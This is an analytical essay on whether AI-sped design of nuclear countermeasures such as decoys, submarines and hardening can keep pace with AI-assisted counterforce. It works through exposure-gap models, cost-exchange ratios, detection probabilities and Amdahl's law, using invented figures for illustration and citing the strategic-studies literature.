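# Can AI-designed nuclear countermeasures keep pace with AI-assisted counterforce?

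## How nuclear forces survive, and how they could be disarmed

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack, so nuclear-armed states have spent decades hiding, burying, moving and multiplying them, while their rivals have looked for ways to find and destroy them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help with both efforts. AI software can pick out a missile truck in satellite images, and it can also help an engineer design a decoy truck that fools that kind of software.

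Throughout, the attacker is the state that seeks the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, whether or not it intends to strike. The defender is the state trying to keep its ability to retaliate. A state can be both, as the United States is when it searches for other countries' submarines while hiding its own.

### Retaliation, and three ways to defeat it

A secure second strike is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, because striking first is suicidal when both rivals have it. The Cold War name for this condition is mutually assured destruction (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). The size of the peacetime arsenal matters much less than how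 much of it would survive an attack and get through the enemy's defences. Britain and France never tried to match Russia's numbers. As Gottemoeller (2021) explains in *The Standstill Conundrum*, they sized their forces to penetrate Moscow's missile defences.

Specialists disagree about how much damage counts as "unacceptable", which is a political judgement. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. US policy has long leaned instead towards damage limitation, which means destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce the retaliation, even without preventing it, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

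An attacker can go after a second strike by three routes, which Lalwani set out as follows.

1. Destroy the weapons before they launch. An attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, as opposed to its cities, is counterforce. A counterforce attack that gets everything is a "splendid first strike". It requires the location of every submarine and every missile truck, and nearly simultaneous hits on all of them. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be enough to lose.
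2. Cut the links that command them. Leaders need radars and satellites to see an attack coming, and radio links to order a reply. A missile crew that never receives the order may never fire.
3. Intercept what survives. Missile defences try to destroy the retaliating missiles or their warheads in flight.

Defenders have prepared for the loss of command. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

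The effects of the three routes multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defender has 300 warheads. A first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving 30. Broken communications keep a third of those from launching, and interceptors stop three quarters of the other 20, so five arrive. If the first strike destroys only half the force and the other proportions stay the same, 150 warheads survive, 100 launch and 25 arrive. Interceptors would probably stop a smaller share of 100 warheads than of 20, so more than 25 would arrive. Much of the attacker's success therefore depends on the first strike, and most of the defender's effort goes into countering it.

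### The defender's countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything the defender does to keep its forces able to survive an attack or to reach their targets. Countermeasures fall into seven families, three of which keep the attacker from knowing where those forces are.

Ballistic-missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by staying undetected. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, so searchers depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide underwater. Mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles, survive by moving. Russia and China both drive them between hiding places. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an attacker must find a launcher and then track it long enough for a weapon to arrive, because a picture taken an hour ago may no longer show where the launcher is. Launchers can also be protected by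 decoys, dummy vehicles that look and drive like the real ones. Each decoy gives the attacker one more thing to watch and perhaps to hit, and makes the attacker somewhat less sure of every real detection.

Hardening can protect a target even when the attacker knows exactly where it is. Lalwani's example was a command bunker some 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A simpler method is to build more missiles, since the attacker must destroy or intercept each one. China is now expanding its arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2023) put it on course to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

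Other delivery systems can bypass an attacker's defences against ordinary missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, which missile interceptors could not stop. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American missile shield would probably encourage more weapons of this sort.

Keeping weapons on higher alert shortens the time an attacker has to destroy them before they leave their silos or bases. The best-known form is launch on warning, in which the defender fires its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. If this works, the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. Gottemoeller describes a similar posture, in which the United States and Russia keep land-based missiles ready to fire while an attack is under way. Higher alert also leaves the defender less time to notice a false alarm. Goldstein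 and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine frightened states going further, by giving more people launch authority or by rigging arsenals to fire unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. They call such steps extraordinarily dangerous because each would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

### Why "offence" and "defence" mislead

Missile defence can help a state that strikes first by intercepting the warheads that survive its attack and are launched in retaliation. Interceptors that could do little against 300 warheads might cope if the first strike left only 30.

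China and Russia have made this accusation against Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) describes a disarming first strike followed by the interception of a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, notes that earlier joint statements had raised the worry only briefly. He also notes that neither country has announced a large-scale homeland shield of its own, so they lose little by making the argument. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counters that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends mainly on its use, and that Beijing and Moscow would object to strong American missile defences in any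 form. Both points may well be right, but a Chinese planner still has to plan for what the interceptors could do after a first strike.

The missiles a defender is protecting are also weapons for destroying another country. American submarine missiles and Russian mobile missiles are accurate enough to take part in a first strike, as Gottemoeller acknowledges, even if their owners would hold some back for retaliation.

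Sensors and satellites can also serve either an attacker or a defender. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of small, cheap satellites in low orbit. A large constellation of them could help an attacker follow mobile launchers if it carried cameras. With warning sensors and radios, it could replace the few big satellites that a defender now relies on for early warning and communications, and it would be far harder to disable. "Attacker" and "defender" therefore describe what a state is trying to do, rather than the hardware it has.

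### The cost-exchange ratio

Neither side can win this contest by invention alone, because the other side can usually build more of something. The cost-exchange ratio measures how much one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending. The idea comes from Cold War arguments over missile defence, and *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) illustrates it with round numbers. Suppose one more nuclear missile costs the defender $1 million, and the interceptor needed to stop it costs the attacker $10 million. The ratio is then 10 to 1 against the attacker.

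Small changes in the assumptions change the ratio a lot. If the attacker fires two interceptors at every missile to allow for misses, the ratio becomes 20 to 1. If each missile also releases four decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the warhead, there are five objects to shoot at and the ratio becomes 100 to 1, ignoring the cost of the decoys. If the attacker learned to pick out the warhead, the ratio would return to 20 to 1, even if its interceptors got no cheaper.

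Actual estimates for a shield in space are worse than the textbook case. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system roughly like the one Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of that would be spent on buying the system, and about 70 per cent of the purchase cost would go on interceptors in orbit. The War Zone reported in *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* that there would be 7,800 of these, which together could engage ten missiles at once. That works out at 780 interceptors and roughly $70 billion for each missile in a simultaneous launch.

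The reason is that orbital motion leaves most of the interceptors over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, as Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) show in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. The constellation also wears out, and they expect about a fifth of it to need replacing every year.

An unfavourable cost ratio does not settle the matter by itself. Winter-Levy put the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, and a state with that advantage could in principle spend ten times as much as its opponent on each exchange and still keep buying. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, reasonably objects to letting the ratio alone rule out missile defence, partly because doing so assumes that the opponent knows the true ratio and trusts its own figures. The ratio shows which side can add the next unit more cheaply, but a government may have reasons to keep paying the higher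 price.

The same calculation applies to warheads against silos and to surveillance satellites against decoy trucks. For silos, the result has shifted sharply in the attacker's favour.

### The case that survivability is eroding

Lieber and Press made the best-known argument for that trend in a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, and a shorter Belfer Center brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They argue that states have relied on hardening, concealment and redundancy to protect their arsenals, and that all three are weakening. Accurate weapons can destroy hardened targets. Remote sensing, meaning observation from satellites, drones and other distant instruments, makes forces harder to hide. The United States and Russia reduced redundancy when they cut their arsenals after the Cold War, which left fewer targets for an attacker to hit.

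On accuracy they offer a striking pair of figures. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 per cent. If each shot is independent of the others, an attacker in 1985 needed 25 such warheads to have a 90 per cent chance against one silo, and in 2017 it needed one. Two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 standing in the first case and about two in the second. (The sum ignores duds, and the chance that one explosion disturbs the next warhead. It also assumes that the missiles are still in the silos.)

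The evidence on concealment is weaker. Lieber and Press note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. They list the improvements since then: radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors, and faster processing of the data they collect. These improvements don't demonstrate an ability to find every launcher in a large country, and Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge. For submarines, they point to periods of the Cold War when the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied, in the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), that none of this gave a technically valid basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable.

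Lieber and Press make a more limited claim in their Belfer Center brief than its reputation suggests. They expect the most powerful countries to keep fielding forces that can survive, while weaker countries with small arsenals struggle to do so. Writing in 2021, Gottemoeller went further. She expected all five long-established nuclear powers to lose concealment at roughly the same time, in 20 or 25 years, because all of them would keep up in sensing and data analysis. If she is right, equal progress would not protect their forces, because each country could find the others' weapons despite efforts to hide them. But her forecast depends on none of the five falling behind, and it gives little weight to new ways of hiding forces that they might invent in the meantime.

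### Do both sides gain equally?

AI that speeds up engineering will do so for anyone who has it. An attacker could get better detection software and cheaper interceptors sooner, and a defender could get better decoys and quieter submarines sooner. The symmetry question is whether those gains cancel out, and there are three main answers to it.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that both sides will speed up but the defender's forces will mostly stay survivable, because the attacker must be nearly certain of destroying every weapon at once, while many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap and low-tech. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, holds that AI helps hiders more, since a defender can test countermeasures on its own forces while the attacker has to guess. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to pull ahead, whether it is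 attacking or defending, because automated engineering would let it build new systems for less than a lagging rival would have to spend to respond.

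## What it means for countermeasures to keep pace

Which of these answers is right depends largely on timing. An excellent decoy does little good if it reaches the field three years after the sensor it should fool. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is probably how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, the threatened state passes through a window of vulnerability. Very rapid AI progress could open such a window, but so could modest progress if the threatened state responds slowly.

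In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe much the same problem from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Defence planners have relied on their own weapons programmes keeping pace with the science that adversaries can draw on. The three expect AI to speed up that science and leave the programmes behind.

### A model of the exposure gap

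The exposure gap is the time between the attacker's fielding of a capability and the defender's fielding of an answer. A simple model, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, splits it into four parts:

exposure gap = notice time + defender's design time + defender's build time − attacker's build time

Both sides' times are measured from the day the attacker begins building. The attacker has its new capability at the end of its build time. The defender must first learn that the attacker is building something, which takes the notice time, and only then can it design and build a countermeasure. The gap is the defender's finishing date minus the attacker's, so it is negative when the defender finishes first.

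The attacker's design time doesn't count toward the defender's wait for a countermeasure, because the attacker finishes designing before that wait begins. An attacker that invents a new sensor in a month instead of four years gets it earlier and can start on the next one sooner, but the defender waits no longer for a countermeasure than before.

| Case (all figures in years) | Notice | Defender's design | Defender's build | Attacker's build | Exposure gap |
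|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow design on both sides | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Design ten times faster on both sides | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 |
| The same, and the attacker builds faster | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Secret software, answered with new hardware | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.25 | 7.15 |
| Secret software, answered with a change of practice | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

When both sides design slowly, the defender goes four years without a countermeasure. If both design ten times faster, that gap shrinks to 0.4 years, or about five months. The equal speed-up helps only the defender here, because only the defender is designing during the gap.

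Faster design can save at most four years, because design took only four of the ten years the defender needed. If the attacker then learns to build in two years what used to take six, the gap rises to 4.4 years, slightly worse than when both sides designed slowly. Construction is harder to speed up than design for both sides, and the gap depends a good deal on which side manages to do so.

Some attacking capabilities need almost no construction. Suppose the attacker trains a better program for finding missile trucks in images it already collects, starts using it within three months, and keeps the project secret for two years. A defender that needs new hardware to respond is exposed for more than seven years. A defender that can respond by changing how its crews drive, hide or use their radios needs only six months once it learns of the program. It is exposed for 2.25 years, mostly before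 it learns of the program.

Five years is an optimistic estimate for building major nuclear hardware. Generous and colleagues point out that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American missile submarine, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. If building takes eleven years instead of five, the gap in the table's second case is 6.4 years. None of this work was an emergency response to a new threat, so these times reflect a peacetime pace rather than the fastest possible one.

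The defender can also do some of the work in advance. If it already has a tested design, its design time is zero, and the gap in the first case closes completely without AI. Generous and colleagues favour something like this. They note that the United States has developed many options it chose not to deploy, and that these don't share the weaknesses of its present forces. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve some means of unacceptable retaliation, at the risk of setting off an arms race. They also warn that there may be no credible way to modify an existing system against a weakness that AI has found, a possibility the model leaves out. In that case design time is infinite, and the defender needs a different system.

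Early warning also helps the defender, although faster design shortens it. If a spy tells the defender about a new sensor halfway through the attacker's four years of design, notice time is minus two years, and the gap in the first case falls from four years to one. With tenfold faster design on both sides, the halfway point is only 0.2 years before construction starts, and the gap becomes minus 0.8 years. The speed-up still helps the defender, but by 1.8 years, half as much as without the spy.

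Arms-control officials have long used a standard of this kind. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. In the model's terms, the exposure gap must be zero or less, which means that noticing the violation and designing and building the response must together take no longer than the violator needs to build. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of arms-control experience that no other standard could keep a verification system workable.

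### Shorter gaps that come more often

Suppose AI makes everything five times faster, including construction and the defender's intelligence work. The four-year gap shrinks to 0.8 years, but the attacker also finishes its next capability sooner. If new capabilities used to arrive every ten years and now arrive every two, the defender is still exposed 40 per cent of the time.

That result holds only if notice time shrinks along with the rest. If the defender still takes a full year to discover what the attacker is building, the gap lasts 1.6 years in every two, leaving the defender exposed 80 per cent of the time. A defender that improves its engineering but not its intelligence-gathering would be worse off in a faster contest than in the slow one.

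The attacker can't use a gap until it has checked that its new capability works, fitted it into a war plan and prepared its forces. If that takes a year, a four-year gap that opens every ten years leaves three usable years in every ten. If everything except this preparation becomes five times faster, the gap shrinks to 0.8 years and closes before the attacker is ready. If the preparation also becomes five times faster, the attacker has 0.6 usable years in every two, which is the same share of the time as before. A general acceleration therefore protects the defender only if the attacker's preparation speeds up less than everything else.

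Winter-Levy argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that states seldom absorb a technology as fast as it appears, because they have to test it, rewrite doctrine and adjust their bureaucracies. This should take longer when the operation has thousands of steps and a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. But an impatient government could skip some of the checks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common life cycle in which people overrate a new technology at first, in a "hype period", and may underrate it later, once it has improved. The overrating would come just after the attacker fields its new capability, when the exposure gap has opened and nobody has much experience with the system. The attacker could then strike during the gap even if its capability was never good enough to exploit it.

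The build time in the formula can also fall without anyone fielding anything new. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, which either might break. The agreement protects the leading country only if it can detect cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. In the worked example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, because both countries keep adding computing power even though neither has visibly advanced. Detection that takes ten months is therefore quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

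Gan's figures describe an assumed scenario about AI agreements, but the same mechanism applies to counterforce too. A country that has built automated satellite factories for commercial reasons could produce a surveillance constellation faster than before, even if it has launched no more satellites than its rival. A defender that counts only the satellites in orbit would overestimate how much warning it would get.

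Gan also treats detection as random, with the same probability every month, which is more realistic than the single figures in the table. If the defender takes one year on average to notice, there is still a 14 per cent chance that it takes more than two. In the second case in the table, a delay of more than two years would widen the gap from 0.4 years to more than 1.4.

The two sides may also improve at different rhythms, even if they improve equally fast on average. If one side gains two points of capability every year and the other gains ten points every five years, they are level after each jump, but the second side is almost ten points behind just before the next one. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model with this kind of mismatch to study states that secretly develop their first bomb. They subtract the world's ability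 to detect such programmes from the proliferator's ability to hide them. Detection starts 30 points ahead. AI then improves concealment along a smooth curve, while detection improves in jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

The points in that model don't measure anything, and Allison and Herzog offer it only as a way of organising the problem. In their case, the searchers move in jumps. In the contest over existing arsenals, the hiders could well be the ones who do, because a new class of submarine comes once in a generation, while an attacker can update its detection software every month.

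A contest of this kind also continues after the defender fields its countermeasures. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) argued that China could counter American efforts to track its mobile missiles. In an exchange of letters, *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long accused them of the "fallacy of the last move", meaning that they had stopped the analysis at China's countermeasures as if the United States could not counter those in turn. Glaser and Fetter agreed that this would be a mistake, but they doubted that the United States could prevail over many rounds against a rich and technologically advanced country.

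Each counter-countermeasure starts a new round of the model, with its own notice, design and build times. To keep pace, the defender has to keep the gap closed, or too short to use, in every round.

### What each side can know

How much notice rivals get depends heavily on what the attacker is doing. Winter-Levy made this point about software that analyses intelligence a state already has. If that software suddenly becomes much better, nothing changes in the physical world, and rivals may not know about the breakthrough. Scattering sensors across the oceans or building a huge missile defence system is much easier to see, which gives rivals time to respond.

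The capabilities that are hardest to notice are also the quickest to field, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. The last two cases in the table therefore combine a long notice time with a very short build time for the attacker. Large construction projects, by contrast, give the defender early warning and several years to use it.

The attacker will also try to lengthen the notice time, and has most reason to do so when the defender could respond easily. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that some capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy learns about them. American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s was partly of this kind. So was CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command. East German intelligence sources described it as a form of electronic warfare that exploited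 particular weaknesses. The Soviet Union could have fixed these fairly easily, which gave the United States a strong reason to keep the programme secret.

The reverse also happened in 1983, when the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio traffic after those defences shot down a Korean airliner. Changing the radio procedures would have been expensive, and the air defence service was likely to resist an overhaul. Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are generally more willing to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

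An attacker that finds a weakness the defender could fix in a month will take great care to hide it. Cheap, simple countermeasures may therefore arrive late and leave an exposure gap, even if they are very quick to design and build, because nobody knew they were necessary. In such cases, a defender would gain more from testing its own forces for weaknesses than from faster engineering.

Hiding a capability has a drawback for the attacker, as Green and Long stress, because a state can't frighten a rival with a weapon the rival has never heard of. If the state simply announces that it can find every submarine, the rival may not believe it, but proving the claim gives the rival a chance to respond. The United States apparently took a middle course with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it misleading information about how. In 1988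 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting such aircraft. Learning that a threat exists therefore doesn't always give the defender enough information to start designing a countermeasure.

Defenders also keep secrets. Lalwani argued that an attacker could be certain it had located every weapon only if it was also certain it had seen through every countermeasure. A truck in a satellite image may be a new type of decoy, and what sounds like a submarine on its usual patrol may be a loudspeaker playing a recording. The attacker can only estimate the exposure gap, because it has to estimate both what it can do and what the defender has secretly done to counter it.

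Like a hidden weapon, a hidden countermeasure won't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it, though it may save the defender's forces in a war. Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that guarantees retaliation but doesn't reveal it in time to deter an attack. A defender would often do best to show that it has a countermeasure but conceal how it works, much as the United States did with stealth.

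Formal information-sharing between the United States and Russia has weakened. Since the 1980s, their arms-control treaties had required data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. New START, which limited the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia offered to observe the main limits for one more year, but without verification, and that President Trump apparently did not reply before the deadline. Satellites and spies still provide a great deal of information, but with fewer inspections, either country could take longer to notice a change in the other's forces.

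Even complete secrecy would not let an attacker rehearse the whole attack. A navy can practise following one submarine, but nobody can practise destroying every submarine, launcher and silo at the same moment. Winter-Levy pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that cyber weapons have the same problem. Trying out malicious software on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker has to test it on a model of the network instead, and the model is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system.

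Partial tests are also biased, because a search system lists the submarines it has found but not those it has missed. Unless the attacker knows from another source how many were at sea, it can't work out what share it has found. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 per cent certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis.

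### Finding nearly everything

Suppose a defender has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, which would be extraordinary by present standards. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine escapes detection.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten submarines, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each one. The task is harder if the defender also has 100 mobile launchers. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher has a 37 per cent chance of finding them all. If it has the original 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding every launcher and every submarine is 22 per cent.

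Glaser and Fetter made a similar calculation for real targets that don't move, the roughly 20 intercontinental missiles that China had in silos in 2015. Assuming that the United States had located every silo, they put the chance that no missile would survive an American first strike at between 55 and 95 per cent, and the chance that no more than one would survive at 90 per cent or higher. If the outcomes were independent, the first estimate corresponds to a probability of between 97 and 99.7 per cent of destroying each silo. Small differences in the chance of destroying one silo therefore become large differences in the chance of destroying them all, even when the attacker knows where every silo is.

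The errors in a real search would often be linked, which breaks the independence assumption. In the extreme case, the attacker relies on a single method that works on every submarine or on none. The chance of finding any given submarine is still 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all ten is now also 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the attacker finds none and the whole fleet survives. If the errors were independent, an attacker that failed to find all ten would usually miss only one.

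Errors can also be linked in a way that hurts the attacker. A hunting force that is slightly too small might cover all ten submarines half the time and leave one, chosen at random, uncovered the other half. Each submarine still has a 5 per cent chance of escaping, but the chance of finding all ten falls to 50 per cent. It can't go lower, because the chance that at least one submarine escapes can't exceed the sum of the ten individual chances, which is 50 per cent. The figure of 0.60 is therefore one point in a range from 0.50 to 0.95.

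Modern search systems probably lie in the upper half of that range, since they combine many sensors through shared software and a flaw in that software would affect every search at once. Relying on shared software improves the attacker's odds of complete success but makes its failures much worse. It also helps the defender, who could save the entire fleet with one secret countermeasure that defeats the software.

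Uncertainty about the 95 per cent figure is also a problem for the attacker. Suppose its analysts think the true figure is equally likely to be 99 or 91 per cent. The average is still 95, and the chance of finding all ten submarines rises slightly, to 65 per cent. But the chance would be 90 per cent if the true figure is 99 and 39 per cent if it is 91, and the analysts have little way of telling which is right because nobody can test the system in full.

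An attacker that wants to destroy all of a defender's forces needs every part of them to be exposed at the same time. If submarines and mobile launchers are each exposed for four years in every ten, and the timing is unrelated, both are exposed at once only 16 per cent of the time. If a single advance in AI data analysis exposes them together, the figure could be as high as 40 per cent. Keeping several kinds of force therefore protects a defender less well against a general breakthrough than against separate ones.

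### How many survivors are enough

These calculations assume that the attacker needs to destroy everything. If a few surviving weapons are enough to deter the attacker, the defender can keep pace while losing most of its force. But on the damage-limitation view, an attack that misses one submarine in ten might still look worthwhile.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the classic statement of the first view in 1969. He judged that real political leaders would recognise any decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder". Glaser and Fetter quote him and agree that, to an American president, very few actions, if any, would be worth the loss of a city.

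But Glaser and Fetter separate that question from the choice a leader faces during a severe crisis. A leader deciding whether to start a crisis compares the risk of retaliation with doing nothing. If he is already in a severe crisis and believes that a massive nuclear attack may be coming anyway, he compares a possible first strike by the enemy with certain retaliation from the enemy forces that survive his own. Losing ten cities instead of a hundred could then be a meaningful improvement, even though either prospect would have kept him from starting the crisis.

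They suggest a range for where meaningful damage limitation begins. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. The upper end is 40 "equivalent megatons", enough to kill about a fifth of the American population. This unit accounts for the fact that the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive yield. The usual formula raises the yield in megatons to the power of two thirds, so a 200-kiloton warhead counts as 0.34 equivalent megatons, and about 117 of them would reach the upper end.

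The defender's position looks quite different at each end of that wide range. In the earlier example of 300 warheads, where five arrived after an effective first strike and 25 after a weaker one, Bundy would have regarded either outcome as ample deterrence. Five is below Glaser and Fetter's range, so the stronger attack would count as meaningful damage limitation. Twenty-five is within their range, so the weaker attack would count by the standard at the upper end but not at the lower end.

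Matthew Kroenig, another participant in the exchange that Green and colleagues published, rejects the search for a threshold. He argues that any president would want to save as much of the country as possible, and that saving millions more people matters at any level of destruction. He accepts that China will keep some ability to retaliate whatever the United States does, but still wants to limit the damage. Glaser and Fetter reply that the survivors of a very large attack might face famine and disease in a country that no longer functioned. They think saving them would still have value, but perhaps not enough to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, especially if the effort made nuclear war more likely.

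Green and Long add a political argument. They see a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, which the side more willing to gamble tends to win. A damage-limiting capability "need not be ironclad" to help a side win, because the weaker side only has to believe that its opponent might be desperate enough to risk using it. Glaser and Fetter concede that this lowers the standard the attacker's capability must meet, but they expect the advantage to be small while the attacker remains very vulnerable, and smaller still if the attacker isn't sure the capability works.

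Bundy's view seems stronger for a deliberate attack in peacetime, when the attacker can always choose to do nothing. It is weaker in a war that is already going badly. A leader who expects to be attacked within hours may settle for destroying most of the enemy's weapons. That leader also may not wait for the year of checking that made a short exposure gap seem unusable, so a gap that poses little danger in an ordinary year could be dangerous in a crisis.

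Suppose a new sensor cuts the number of warheads a defender can be confident of delivering from 100 to 20, and the defender needs four years to restore the number. The defender has no exposure gap by Bundy's standard, but by Kroenig's it has a four-year gap during which the attacker could face 80 fewer warheads in retaliation. The defender can't choose which standard its rival's leaders will apply, so a cautious defender will try to restore all 80. Its rival may then see this as a build-up well beyond what deterrence requires.

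## What AI speeds up on each side: design, testing and construction

The exposure-gap table is based on the assumption that AI makes design ten times faster and leaves construction time unchanged. In real projects, design and construction alternate: an engineer designs a part, a workshop makes it, and the engineer redesigns it after it fails a test. The time AI saves depends on how much of the whole project AI can do, and that share differs greatly between a computer program and a submarine.

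### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard way of working this out in 1967, while arguing about how much a computer gains from many processors running at once. Let f be the share of the original time that goes on work AI speeds up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The term 1 − f is the work that goes on at the old pace, and f/s is what remains of the rest.

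If design takes four years of a ten-year programme, an AI that does it ten times faster cuts that to 0.4 years. The other six years are unchanged, so the programme takes 6.4 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. An AI that designed a million times faster than the human team would save less than five additional months.

After that, most further savings have to come from testing and construction. Suppose each takes three of the remaining six years. Halving the testing time would save 1.5 years, nearly four times as much as any further improvement in design could. Halving both would shorten the programme to 3.4 years.

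The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies Amdahl's law to weapons research. It argues that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up a programme, because people could not run experiments fast enough to keep it supplied with results. The essay still treats a disarming strike as feasible for a state with a large AI lead, because it assumes that AI would also take over much of the systems integration and the preparation for mass production. Its conclusion therefore depends on assumptions about f as well as s.

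The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but engineers with very fast AI designers would probably change that list. They could save time by choosing a design that is easier to make, or by simulating a test instead of running it. They could also lose time by redesigning a system that was already good enough.

### Four classes of project

Both sides' projects fall roughly into four classes: software, operating changes that use existing equipment differently, cheap hardware that a factory can make by the hundred, and large platforms that take years to build. The times and shares below are invented, and they assume that AI speeds up its share of the work tenfold.

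| Class | An attacker's project | A defender's project | Time without AI | Share AI speeds up | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Program that finds launchers in images | Repairs to flaws in a command network | 2 years | 90% | 0.4 years |
| Operating change | New search pattern for existing submarines | New patrol routes and radio habits | 0.5 years | 30% | 0.4 years |
| Cheap hardware | Ground sensors, small drones | Decoys, nets, jammers | 3 years | 50% | 1.7 years |
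| Large platform | Constellation of interceptors | Class of missile submarine | 15 years | 30% | 11 years |

AI speeds up software the most, by a factor of about five. It speeds up operating changes only a little, because crews still have to learn and practise them, but those changes were already quick.

AI helps both sides equally if they work on the same class of project, but not if they work on different ones. Before AI, an attacker could go through seven versions of its detection software while the defender built one new type of submarine. With AI it can go through 28. AI saves more years on the submarine programme than on the software (four against 1.6), but a defender whose only response is a new submarine is still worse off than before.

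AI may also add only modestly to a lead the defender already has. A defender that could field five generations of decoys in the time an attacker took to deploy one satellite constellation might field six with AI. The counterforce essay concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

The classes also overlap. An attack submarine is a large platform, but a navy can update the submarine's sonar software in port. A single orbital interceptor might count as cheap hardware, while the whole constellation, which the essay envisages as about 100,000 interceptors, is a very large platform. If factories and rockets could deliver 50 interceptors a day, deployment would take about five and a half years, however good the design.

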